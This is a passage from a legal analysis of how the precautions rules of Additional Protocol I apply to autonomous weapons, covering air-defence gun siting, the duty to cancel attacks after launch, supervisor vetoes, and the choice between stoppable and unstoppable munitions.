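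The army decides where to put the gun long before any missile arrives, so it can take this precaution however fast the attack is. The gun is a military objective, and the enemy may try to destroy it. It has a short range, so it has to stand close to the airfield, and "the maximum extent feasible" allows for that. But if the far side of the runway offers as good a field of fire as a school playground on the near side, the army has to use the far side. A gun that protects the town itself is a harder case, because moving it away from the houses would leave them undefended. The humanitarian considerations in the definition of "feasible" then count in favour of keeping the gun close.

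Siting also affects where missed shots land. The army can place the gun so that it fires away from the town along the most likely approach. It can also block certain directions in the gun's software or with mechanical stops, neither of which requires a decision during an engagement. Blocking a direction leaves a gap in the defence that the enemy may discover.

Moving civilians away is effective but hard to sustain. It may be feasible to empty the few houses directly under the line of fire, but not to empty a town for years when the gun may rarely fire. The treaty requires parties to "endeavour to remove" civilians, subject to Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which restricts the transfer of people in occupied territory. An occupying army therefore cannot use a gun as a pretext for deporting people who live nearby. Keeping people out of a smaller area is more practical. The ICRC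 mentions barriers as one way armed forces keep civilians out of places where an autonomous weapon is active.

Warning people to take cover is often possible even when a veto is not. If radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive about 67 seconds later. An automatic siren could give people most of that time to get indoors. Radar may detect a low-flying missile much later, and then only people already close to a shelter will reach one in time.

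Protecting civilian aircraft also requires early action. Closing the airspace around the airfield keeps most of them out, but some may stray in. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second takes two minutes to cover 30 kilometres, so if radar detects it at that distance, the crew has time to identify it and take the gun out of automatic mode. If the crew waits until the airliner is 1,500 metres away, they have 6 seconds, less than half of the 13 that the farmland supervisor needed to notice and decide. While the gun is switched off, nothing protects the airfield from a missile. A civilian flight corridor well away from the gun would mean the crew doesn't have to choose between protecting the airliner and the airfield.

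Even a successful interception creates dangerous falling debris, including pieces of the missile, perhaps with a live warhead, and shells that missed. Land-based versions of the Phalanx fire shells that self-destruct in the air. A two-second burst uses about 100 shells, so if 1% failed to self-destruct, one live shell would fall to the ground on average. Steep firing angles and empty land beneath the line of fire reduce the risk further. Software can also limit when a system fires. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and normally does not intercept those heading for open ground.

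### When the defender fails to take precautions

Suppose the army puts the gun in the school playground after all, and the enemy sends a loitering munition to destroy it. Under Article 51(8), one side's violation of Article 51 does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. Article 51 prohibits using civilians as shields. It does not mention failures under Article 58, so Article 51(8) does not directly cover careless siting. But if deliberately hiding a gun behind schoolchildren does not release the attacker from these duties, carelessly putting it near them cannot either.

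The gun remains a military objective, and attacking it in the playground is not automatically unlawful. The attacker must still count the expected harm to the children, choose means that minimise it, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. The gun's position may rule out some precautions, such as waiting for it to move into open country, but the attacker must take any that remain feasible, which could include waiting until the school is empty.

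## Whether the duty to cancel an attack continues after release

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. An attack with an ordinary shell starts when the crew fires and ends within a minute or so. But when a munition searches farmland for two hours, lawyers disagree about when the attack begins and whether anyone still has a duty to stop it after launch.

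### When the attack begins

Additional Protocol I treats an attack as an act of violence against the enemy but does not specify when such an act begins. One approach is to ask when the weapon first directly endangers someone. According to Sari's summary, the SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) considered three possible moments. The danger could begin at activation, when the weapon starts comparing what it senses with its target profiles, when it identifies an object as a possible target, or only when it selects that object for a strike.

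Suppose a headquarters learns 30 minutes into the search that refugees are heading for the farmland, and the munition selects the lorry 10 minutes later. If the attack begins at activation, it has been under way for half an hour when the report arrives. If it begins at selection, it lasts only for the 20-second dive and has not started when the report arrives. The headquarters should call off the munition in either case, because the treaty's wording is "cancelled or suspended", and a commander can cancel an attack that has not started.

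When the attack starts matters more for precautions that have to come before it, such as verifying the target. If it starts at activation, they must be finished by then and can't be completed in flight. The lawyer Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, thinks much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are lawful comes from different ideas of what an "attack" covers. On the narrowest reading, each firing is an attack. Kwik thinks this would essentially rule out autonomous weapons, presumably because a person would have to assess every shot.

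The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, but dates each attack from the weapon's activation. This has odd results. If the munition searches for two hours and strikes nothing, there was no attack, but if it dives in the last minute, an attack had been under way for almost two hours, though no one could have said so at the time. If a ship's crew leaves a Phalanx in automatic mode for three weeks, its attack on an incoming missile may have begun three weeks earlier.

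These oddities do little practical harm, and counting strikes separately protects civilians. An attacker cannot justify killing a family in one strike by pointing to the vehicles destroyed in three others, unless all the strikes were part of one concerted attack.

Lawyers draw opposite conclusions from landmines, the obvious precedent. The ICRC points out that, under the CCW's amended mines protocol, several rules normally reserved for attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine. Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, argues that an attack takes place when a weapon releases force against a selected target, relying partly on an older commentary's treatment of mine-laying.

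### Whether the duty ends at launch

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) writes that an attacker must keep applying the law, and cancel an attack that becomes unlawful, until "the attack is actually launched". He adds that an attacker cannot cancel some attacks, such as a missile launch, once they have started. Taken literally, this wording would end the duty over the farmland at minute 0.

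But Jensen also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. That ability would be of little use to a munition in flight if the duty had ended when it left the launcher. He may mean that an autonomous weapon "launches" its attack only when it commits to a target, but he does not explain this. His only example, taken from an experts' manual on cyber warfare, concerns an operator who monitors a computer network while waiting for permission to attack it.

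It makes more sense for the duty to last as long as someone can still act on it. Jensen's examples are attacks that nobody can physically stop, which excuses the people who launched them but does not show that launch ends the duty in every case. The treaty contains no such cut-off. If it did, a crew that could steer a laser-guided bomb away from a bus would have no duty under this clause to do so.

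### Assessing every strike in advance

The ICRC treats an attack as beginning at activation mainly because it believes that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. It reasons that, because the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself once activated, legal assessments "can only be made before the activation". The user must therefore consider everything that might trigger a strike anywhere in the area and at any time during the flight, including any reasonably foreseeable change.

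The ICRC would confine these weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. That excludes a civilian vehicle that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front, because it is a military objective only while they are using it. In an ICRC example close to the farmland case, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle would be an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. If the commander knew that lorries of that shape used the road, the launch itself was unlawful.

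However, the ICRC also wants attackers to collect information during the attack where feasible, and it wants weapons designed so that a user can monitor the situation and intervene in time. This conflicts with the claim that people can make assessments only before activation. A supervisor who recognises the lorry on video and aborts the dive has made a legal assessment forty minutes after activation. A weapon that can strike without human intervention is still autonomous if a person is able to intervene.

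The ICRC's position is consistent if people must assess an attack before activating the weapon but may also assess it afterward. The first assessment covers the dangers they can foresee, and later ones can cover the rest. But this reading weakens the ICRC's argument about timing, because if people can also assess an attack during the weapon's flight, the need for human assessment is no longer a reason to date the attack from activation.

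Weapons that do not allow a person to intervene raise a second difficulty. The ICRC would require these to destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve the military purpose of the launch. The duty to cancel instead applies when an attack turns out to be unlawful. When the munition dives at the lorry, the search is still serving its military purpose, so the backup does not deactivate the munition. The backup limits how long the munition remains dangerous but cannot replace a person able to call off a strike.

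The ICRC also leaves unclear how much of this it regards as existing law. It derives the need for timely intervention from the present duty to cancel, but recommends writing the requirement into a new treaty. A government that opposed the requirement could argue that a new treaty would be unnecessary if the obligation already existed. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what the present rules require, and that a treaty would settle the matter.

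### What remains to be verified after launch

Sari argues that an attacker cannot finish verifying a target when the weapon is activated, because the treaty requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", which are particular objects. The table applies his four elements of verification to the farmland.

| Element | What people can do before launch | What remains until the munition finds a vehicle |
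|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Study images and reports of the area | Sensing the particular vehicle |
| Reliability assessment | Decide how close a match must be | Measuring how well this vehicle matches |
| Legal characterisation | Establish that enemy air-defence vehicles are military objectives | Normally nothing |
| Individuation | Nothing, because there is no particular vehicle yet | Confirming that this vehicle is one of them |

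Military practice supports him. Under Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete verification, and forces must keep reassessing the target until they attack it. NATO's targeting procedure ends with "positive identification", in which someone confirms that the object about to be struck is the one approved earlier. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the ICTY's judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept an unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls.

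Sari argues that no autonomous weapon could be lawful if only people may make the legal determinations and nobody can complete them before the weapon has found a particular target. The ICRC does not believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, so Sari concludes that it must let machines do part of the work of making these determinations.

The ICRC may be able to avoid this difficulty if a munition can search only a fenced depot and the commander has established that every vehicle inside is an enemy tank. The commander has then verified whichever tank the munition selects. Sari would say that nobody has yet identified the particular tank, but it is hard to see what further check would protect a civilian. This method works only while the fence is intact and no other vehicle enters. It fails over the farmland because other vehicles can enter by the road.

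Lawyers also disagree about how specific a military objective has to be. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report that some would accept a class of targets, such as enemy tanks, while others insist on one particular target. This dispute is about the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but anyone who accepts a class of targets under that ban will probably find Sari's reading of verification too strict.

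Sari makes the same argument about proportionality as about verification. Nobody can weigh the civilian harm of a strike against its military value until the weapon has chosen a target, so he considers activation "the wrong legal moment" for most precautions. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, come close to the opposite view in *Out of the Loop*. They consider the commander's order to send the weapon into battle the decisive moment. The commander makes the proportionality judgment by sending a specific weapon, with specific settings, to a specific place.

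Both views have some merit. The treaty forbids deciding to launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a commander can form an expectation without knowing which vehicle the munition will choose. But that expectation becomes less reliable during the flight. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this, writing that using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it, partly because civilians' daily routines change. Daniele Amoroso, in a 2020 book that Sari cites, considers settling proportionality at the planning stage adequate only for weapons that carry out preplanned missions and do not loiter.

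According to Sari, an attacker can handle any assessments that remain after activation in three ways. People can make them using data sent back by the weapon's sensors, but this slows the attack. The weapon can make them itself, though Sari doubts that present software can judge proportionality. Or designers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This third approach requires less advanced technology, but a munition that broke off near every farmhouse and parked car would strike few targets. Schmitt and Thurnher also mention changing the weapon's settings in flight. After the report at minute 30, for example, an operator could raise the level of certainty required for a strike. That would not save the lorry if the lorry matched the target profile very closely.

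### Whether a person has to do the assessing

Jensen mainly argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. He would require the "best application possible" of the law, and machines may one day apply it better than people can. If software eventually recognised lorries more reliably than tired supervisors do, insisting on human judgment would lead to more civilian deaths.

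He supports this with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot attacks through bad weather without a good view of the target. A targeting cell that included a lawyer has already reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the weapon, and the weapon guides itself. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis, and nobody thinks this makes the attack unlawful.

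The example shows that the person who delivers a weapon need not be the one who assesses the target. But people in the targeting cell had assessed that particular target, and nobody has assessed the lorry, so the example does not show that an attack can go ahead without any human assessment. Jensen's case for machines therefore depends on his reading of the text and on how good the software is. He accepts that a state may not use a weapon that cannot meet the legal standard.

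The ICRC stresses that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Sari replies that the phrase does not limit the instruments those people may use. He also considers the objection that software cannot doubt, so perhaps only a person can apply the rule that an attacker must presume someone is a civilian "in case of doubt". He answers that a weapon produces the result the rule requires if it holds fire when its confidence falls below a set level. The remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level.

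In Sari's view, the duty to verify does not prevent an attacker from leaving all four elements to a machine, provided that the machine can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. But if people could feasibly do some of the work more reliably than the machine, the attacker has to involve them, other things being equal.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac of SIPRI found three positions among governments and experts. Some hold that only people can carry out the rules. Others care mainly about the results, so in principle machines could do part of the work. A third group holds that only people are responsible, but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where that reduces unlawful harm. In 2019 the CCW expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The SIPRI researchers point out that this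 agreement does not determine who, or what, may perform each task.

Bruun and colleagues, who held a workshop with 27 legal experts in 2022, report broad agreement that the law allows people to rely on autonomous functions within limits, but there is no agreement on where those limits lie. The limits determine whether software may perform the duty to cancel an attack. If it may, a safeguard inside the munition that breaks off a mistaken dive fulfils the duty. Otherwise, the safeguard is only an aid, and the attacker still needs a person with a link to the munition wherever that is feasible.

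### If nobody is watching

Suppose two armies launch identical munitions over similar farmland. The first army's supervisor is watching the video but gets distracted and doesn't notice the lorry. The second army has the same video link but leaves it switched off. The duty to cancel begins only when a problem "becomes apparent". If a mistake in plain view counts as apparent, the first army may have breached the duty. The second army seems legally safer, although it took less care.

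The best argument for accepting that result is that the duty is conditional. A law that requires drivers to stop if they see an accident does not require them to look for accidents. The treaty's negotiators told attackers to "do everything feasible" to verify targets, but they did not include a requirement to keep watch in the clause on cancelling. Armed forces also often fire at places that nobody can observe, and nobody thinks they breach this clause each time.

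A duty to watch can be derived from other parts of Article 57. Sari argues that verification is unfinished while the munition is still searching, and that the attacker must do everything feasible to complete it. If a working camera and a supervisor would make the identification more reliable, switching off the camera is a failure to verify. The duty of constant care also supports a duty to watch. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' study of the law on cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, says that constant care requires "situational awareness at all times", and Jensen applies this to autonomous cyber systems. He would let a machine maintain that awareness, but he does not suggest that an attacker can do without it.

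This second argument is stronger because it gives effect to every part of the article. If watching the video was feasible, the second army has breached the duty to verify, even if nothing became apparent. Nobody had to watch if no link was possible, and the lawfulness of the attack then depends on the decision to launch.

The duty to cancel is stricter than the duty to watch, however. An army may decide that watching is not feasible because its transmitter would give away its position, but the treaty's clause on cancelling, read strictly, has no feasibility exception once a supervisor has seen the lorry. When nobody was watching, investigators should therefore examine the reason as carefully as they would examine a supervisor's failure to abort.

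Instead of watching constantly or not at all, an operator could switch on the video link for a brief look at regular intervals. If a civilian enters the area every four hours on average, the chance that someone enters during an unwatched two-hour search is 39%. With a look every ten minutes, the chance that someone has entered unseen since the last look is at most about 4%. This assumes that each look covers the whole area, which a munition's camera may not be able to do. Even so, an army that rejected constant supervision as too dangerous would have to explain why it could not look occasionally.

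### When only the munition detects the problem

The munition's sensors may pick up a sign of civilians that no person sees. The ICRC's premise that people must judge lawfulness suggests that nothing is apparent until a person knows of it. Criminal law suggests the same. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that a war-crimes conviction requires a guilty state of mind, and that only natural persons can be guilty under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court. A sensor reading that never left the munition would not prove that its operator knew of any civilians.

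However, a state can fail to take precautions even when no one has committed a crime, and the case for treating the munition's reading as the attacker's knowledge is stronger there, because the munition is the attacker's means of observing the target. If an army sent a scout who saw children but had no way to report it, the army could hardly defend that arrangement by saying that headquarters didn't know. Jensen's requirement that a weapon be able to cancel an attack based on evidence it has gathered itself also assumes that such evidence matters.

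Schmitt and Thurnher offer a useful test, although they devised it for doubt about a target's status. The weapon should not attack if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would hold fire. In one of their examples, a sensor estimates from a person's size that they may be a child, which makes them much less likely to be a combatant.

This test could demand too much if applied to raw data. A munition's video might contain a clue that an analyst would need an hour to find, which is far longer than the munition's dive lasts. A fairer test considers what the software identified in time and what its designers could reasonably have enabled it to identify. Schmitt and Thurnher use the term "shut-down criteria" for the built-in limits at which a weapon either disengages or requests guidance from an operator. The choice of these criteria largely determines whether a sensor reading will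 protect anyone.

Counting the munition's sensor readings does not help the lorry's driver, because they give no reason to stop the attack. Only someone with other evidence, such as a supervisor who can see crates of vegetables on the video, could recognise the mistake.

### A veto too short to use

Some supervisors have a veto but almost no time to use it. If a munition displays its chosen target only five seconds before hitting it, its supervisor will almost never stop a wrong strike, since the supervisor in the 20-second dive needed 13 seconds to notice a mistake and decide what to do.

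The supervisor does not breach the duty to cancel, because the mistake did not become apparent in time. But the attacker cannot use the veto as proof that someone verified the target, since nobody had time to check it. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, argue that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. Someone who lets five seconds run out without understanding the situation exercises no more control. Roff and Moyes were describing a policy standard, not interpreting Article 57, so their argument supports this reading only by analogy.

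Amoroso and Tamburrini, who proposed the scale of human control from L1 to L5, expect the operator to act as a fail-safe who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. This requires designers to give operators understandable information about what the system is doing and why. A red box shown around a vehicle for five seconds does not meet that standard. In the CCW talks, some delegations similarly feared that having a person merely rubber-stamp a machine's targets would take the system outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and so outside any new rules.

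A short veto is sometimes useful. A supervisor who has already heard about the refugees and decided to stop the next dive does not need 13 seconds. The abort takes 5 seconds: 1 for the picture, 1 to press the button, 1 for the command and 2 for the munition to pull away. It might just succeed, but that supervisor should already have recalled the munition. The veto is more useful for preventing a second mistake after a first.

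No rule sets a minimum number of seconds for a veto, but an army can measure how often its supervisors cancel mistaken attacks. It could insert 50 wrong targets into realistic exercises, without telling the supervisors when to expect them, and count how many of those attacks they cancel. If they cancel only two, a commander deciding whether to launch should treat the munition as practically unsupervised.

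A nominal veto can also put the blame on the wrong person. A supervisor with five seconds to cancel an attack could face the same accusation as the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not stopping the missile that hit the F/A-18. But five seconds leave very little of the discretion on which the British manual bases the duty of precaution. Responsibility for a wrong strike should therefore fall mainly on the people who accepted so short a delay when they designed the weapon or chose to use it.

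## Whether it is lawful to choose a weapon that cannot be stopped

A gun crew cannot stop a shell after firing it, yet firing one is often lawful. Defenders of autonomous weapons therefore ask why the law should treat a munition without a radio link differently.

### The comparison with older weapons

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, proposed that attackers must always have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, quoted in Adam Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), replied that this would arguably outlaw whole classes of weapons going back to the sling. Nobody could recall an arrow or a cannonball, and commanders have only recently been able to redirect or abort a projectile in flight.

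The law also judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect at launch. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, but it unpredictably kills fifteen. The attacker has not broken the proportionality rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that view, an operator who cannot contact a munition has no duty to cancel the attack, just as a gun crew has none once its shell is in the air.

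In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), Christopher Ford, a US Army lawyer, sees no legal difference between a wire-guided missile, which an operator steers in flight, and a Tomahawk cruise missile, which follows a program, if the program can express the control that the law requires and it is reasonably certain how the weapon will behave in its surroundings. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly accept that people may have to make some judgments earlier than usual. The US delegation told a CCW meeting in 2016 that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's development and use, not only at the moment of engagement.

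None of this shows that an attacker's duties end at launch. Ford says it would not be enough to take care when deploying a weapon and then ignore it while it loiters for months. He thinks the operator of a cruise missile with a video feed and an abort function must watch the video and abort if the balance between civilian harm and military advantage changes significantly. Scharre and Horowitz were criticising one proposed definition of human control, not defending every weapon that falls outside it.

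Marco Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the argument even less support. He is hopeful about the technology, but he would require an autonomous weapon to receive constant updates on military advantage, which is impossible for a munition without a communications link. In a passage that Ford quotes, Sassòli calls this problem the most serious legal argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous "over considerable periods of time". He also writes that using a weapon is unlawful if its technology cannot meet a legal requirement.

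The comparison shows that the law does not forbid every weapon nobody can stop, but governments have long restricted some of them. A Hague convention of 1907, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. It also required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed.

### What changes when the weapon searches for a target

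A long flight is not new. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile, the AGM-129A, with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which would take about four hours to cover at 500 miles an hour. But somebody had to choose its target before launch, so if it hit a hospital, investigators could ask what the planners knew about that building. They could not ask the same about the lorry in the farmland case, because nobody had chosen it or knew it would be there. In this respect a searching munition differs in kind from a shell or a cruise missile and is more like a mine, which also strikes something nobody has chosen. Governments have made special rules for mines since 1907.

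The length of the search is a difference of degree, though a large one. If a civilian enters the farmland every four hours on average, the chance that someone enters is 0.3% during a shell's flight and 39% during a two-hour search. The target's value can also change during the search. Ford imagines a battle against three enemy battalions of 58 tanks each, in which destroying each surviving tank becomes more valuable as others are lost. A ceasefire could sharply reduce the target's value. If one began fifty minutes into the search, shells already in the air would land within a minute, but the munition could still strike an hour later.

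A larger search area also gives the crew more ground to check. If a shell endangers people within 100 metres, the crew needs to check roughly 0.03 square kilometres. A munition searching 20 square kilometres covers over 600 times as much ground. A reconnaissance drone can check a crossroads just before the crew fires, but it cannot look at every field and road in the search area at once. The commander therefore has to rely on estimates of traffic, which are less reliable than observation.

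The munition over the farmland destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit the wrong target only once. Other autonomous weapons can strike repeatedly after a single activation. An artillery crew also fires many shells, but it can hold the next salvo if it hears that the last one hit a refugee convoy. The operator of a weapon without a communications link cannot make that second decision, which is closer to a difference in kind than in degree. Cluster bombs also strike many times after a single release, though within seconds. According to the ICRC, the Convention on Cluster Munitions permits comparable weapons only if they have fewer than ten submunitions, each of which detects a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself.

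Repeated strikes are especially dangerous when they share a cause of error. Suppose five munitions each meet a lorry, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for an air-defence vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five make the mistake is about one in three million. But if their common software cannot recognise that model of lorry, all five may strike.

### The ICRC's argument from the choice of weapon

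The duty in Article 57 to minimise incidental civilian harm covers the choice of weapon. Even if an unstoppable munition is no worse in principle than a shell, it can still be the wrong choice, as a shell sometimes is. The ICRC concludes that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon.

Speed is its main example. If a munition strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the attacker cannot use that speed as an excuse, because the attacker chose the munition. The attacker may have been required to use another weapon if one was feasible and would have reduced civilian harm by allowing a person to intervene. The ICRC applies the same reasoning when an autonomous weapon makes a warning impossible, and when an attacker can choose between two autonomous weapons, only one of which a person can quickly deactivate.

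This argument does not depend on when an attack begins or on whether a machine may apply the law. It also does not make any weapon unlawful in all circumstances. A lawful use of an unlinked munition could become unlawful once a shipment of linked ones arrives.

Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, but they think the law forbids using one if a human-controlled weapon would be expected to cause less collateral damage, would be just as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. They call this rule the key to the controversy. The ICRC is less firm, saying only that an attacker "may" have to switch weapons.

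The rule fits the lorry case imperfectly. Incidental harm usually means harm to civilians near a lawful target, such as passengers on a bus beside an air-defence vehicle. Here, the munition has mistaken the lorry itself for the target, so the commander's lawyer could argue that the rule on choosing weapons does not apply. The duty to verify targets would still apply, and choosing a weapon with a camera and a link may be a feasible way to verify them. Schmitt and Thurnher reason similarly that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if it is feasible to use other sensors that would measurably improve identification.

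### Whether the stoppable weapon does less harm

Under the rule on choosing weapons, an operator's ability to stop a weapon after release matters only if it reduces harm to civilians, and a weapon that can be stopped may be worse in other ways. The radio that receives the stop command takes up weight and power that could have gone to a better sensor. The only alternative that can be stopped may be an aircraft with a 500-pound bomb, while the munition that cannot be stopped has a warhead of a few kilograms.

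Suppose an unlinked munition chooses the wrong vehicle in 20 out of 1,000 dives, while a linked one with a cheaper sensor does so in 30. If supervisors stop 15 of those 30 mistakes, the linked munition makes 15 wrong strikes and is the safer choice. If they stop only 5, it makes 25 and is the more dangerous one. For the linked munition to be safer, supervisors have to catch more than this share of its mistakes:

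*1 − (error rate without a link ÷ error rate with a link)*

Here the share is one third. If both munitions were equally accurate, it would be zero, so the link would be worth having even if supervisors rarely caught anything. The formula leaves out correct attacks that a supervisor wrongly aborts. Each of these may lead to another launch and another chance of error.

The autonomous weapon may also be safer than one with a person at the controls. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that it might have more discriminating sensors or carry a non-lethal payload. Sassòli points out that a robot has no survival instinct, so it can delay using force until the last moment, when it is clear the attack is legitimate. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming straight at it and could not wait. If an autonomous weapon did cause less harm than the alternatives, the rule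 could oblige a commander to use it. However, these advantages were predictions, since both articles date from 2013 or 2014 and discuss fully autonomous weapons as a future technology.

### Feasible with which equipment

A battery commander may have only munitions without a data link, while the brigade keeps linked ones in a depot two hours away. The state could have bought linked ones for every unit five years ago. Whether a stoppable weapon was feasible depends on whether we count only what the commander had, or also what the brigade held and what the state could have bought.

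Schmitt and Thurnher compare an autonomous weapon with other "readily available" systems, and the ICRC considers weapons that were feasible to use "in the circumstances". Both phrases suggest that the comparison is with the weapons the force has now. Weapons in the depot may also count if there is time to wait for them. If the air-defence vehicle will stay put until evening, the commander can send for a linked munition, but not if the vehicle is about to fire at a rescue helicopter.

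The rule is harder to apply to earlier purchases because it addresses people who plan or decide upon an attack, and a purchasing office hardly does either. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but Schmitt and Thurnher explain that reviewers examine a weapon's intended use, not the precautions that depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. An army could therefore buy only munitions without a data link and pass every review, and its commanders could truthfully say that they had no alternative. Kimberley Trapp argues that states must develop capabilities in keeping with their resources. Such a duty would close this loophole, but the treaty does not expressly impose it.

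A commander who has no weapon that can be stopped after release can always decide not to attack, and the lack of a better weapon never excuses an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack. An army also could not claim that it had no stoppable weapon if its crews had removed the radios to gain ten minutes of flying time.

Cost matters mainly because it makes some weapons scarce. By the day of the attack, the army has already paid for its munitions, and the commander has to consider how many are left. A commander with ten linked munitions and forty unlinked ones has good reason to save the linked ones for villages and use the others over empty desert. Crews can be scarce too. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that operating a single Predator drone takes at least 55 people.

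According to Schmitt and Thurnher, attackers must accept a greater risk to their own forces only if a reasonable attacker in their position would do so. This makes using the Harpy relatively easy to justify, because the alternative may be to send an aircrew within range of the missiles that the target radar guides. It is much harder to justify if the alternative is a linked munition whose supervisor sits in a bunker 100 kilometres from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher also reject the view, which they acknowledge some commentators hold, that keeping one's own forces safe is a military advantage to weigh against civilian deaths.

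### Three weapons at sea and in a town

The rule can lead to different results for the same force in different places. Suppose a force has a searching munition without a link, the same munition with a link, and a missile that a crew locks on to a target the crew can see. The missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, and nobody can stop it.

| Weapon | Open sea, against enemy missile boats | Town, against air-defence vehicles |
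|---|---|---|
| Munition searching for two hours without a link | Probably lawful if radar shows no other vessels near the search area | Unlawful if the commander can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it |
| Same munition with a link and a supervisor | Required only if the link would protect civilians and transmitting would not unduly endanger the ship | Lawful if the supervisor can see the street and abort in time, and the expected harm is not excessive |
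| Missile locked on to a visible target | Lawful, but the crew need not come within range of the boats' missiles if that risk is unreasonable | Often the best choice if the crew can see the vehicle and what is around it |

Military targets are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones at sea. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to recognise a type of military submarine. The same should hold for weapons designed to recognise some surface warships, although a small missile boat may be harder to tell from a fishing boat.

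In the town, the missile may be safer than the supervised munition, even though nobody can stop the missile, because a person has identified the vehicle and there are only 30 seconds in which a bus could drive into danger. Being able to stop a weapon is therefore not always the most valuable precaution.

The answers depend on the circumstances. If a fishing fleet approaches the search area, the case for using the linked munition is much stronger. If the enemy jams radio links in the town, the linked munition is no better than the unlinked one, and the commander has to use the missile or wait. An urgent need to destroy the air-defence vehicle may justify accepting more incidental harm, but it does not improve the munition's ability to recognise lorries.

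### Limits on time and area instead of a veto

A limit set before launch can sometimes protect civilians as well as a veto would. If the nearest fishing boats are 60 kilometres from the search area and can travel at 20 kilometres an hour, none can arrive for three hours. A munition that reliably shuts down after two hours will not encounter them. The calculation is simple:

*longest search without an arrival = distance to the nearest civilians ÷ their top speed*

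A search before release works only if the commander has located everyone who is in the target area or could reach it before impact. On land, a search often cannot find them all. A lorry 10 kilometres away can arrive in ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, and people may already be inside the area, hidden in houses or under trees.

Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposes a more general test for whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. It has three factors:

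- the longest possible time between losing the ability to abort or divert the weapon and its last possible strike
- the size and nature of the area where it may strike
- its discernment, meaning how well it distinguishes among targets and takes account of their surroundings

Under a standard that Cook proposes in addition to existing law, a weapon that does badly on one or two factors has to do well on the rest.

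An anti-personnel mine does badly on time, because it can stay active for decades, and on discernment, because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or an animal. Cook would allow for mines in places that civilians cannot enter, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The American AMRAAM air-to-air missile does well, since it flies for only a few minutes and pursues a designated aircraft. Cook places ACTUV, an uncrewed vessel, between the two. The Pentagon's DARPA planned it to track submarines for up to 90 days, and he suggests having it surface regularly to check in with an operator. The prototype was in fact a surface ship, but regular check-ins would still shorten the time without human control.

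Without a link, the farmland munition would probably fail the test, because it searches for two hours over an area with a road and cannot reliably distinguish a lorry from an air-defence vehicle. Over the empty sea, it might pass. These results are sensible, but Cook gives no scale or weights for the factors. He accepts that this leaves a large grey area, but replies that the proportionality rule is just as vague.

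Letting one factor make up for another is a more serious problem, because the expected number of mistakes grows with each of them. A reusable weapon might mistake only one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target while watching a road that 500 such vehicles use each day. In two hours it would encounter about 42 of them and make an average of 0.04 mistakes, but over 90 days it would encounter 45,000 and make an average of 45. A low error rate therefore cannot make up for an almost unlimited search in a busy place.

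Commanders can also give a weapon detailed instructions in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest setting a maximum level of expected civilian harm for each type of target. They think accepting one civilian death to destroy a tank would generally be reasonable during intense fighting. If no civilian death would be justified, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit of one. Ford suggests programming a weapon to destroy five tanks and return, so that it has little time to act on outdated information.

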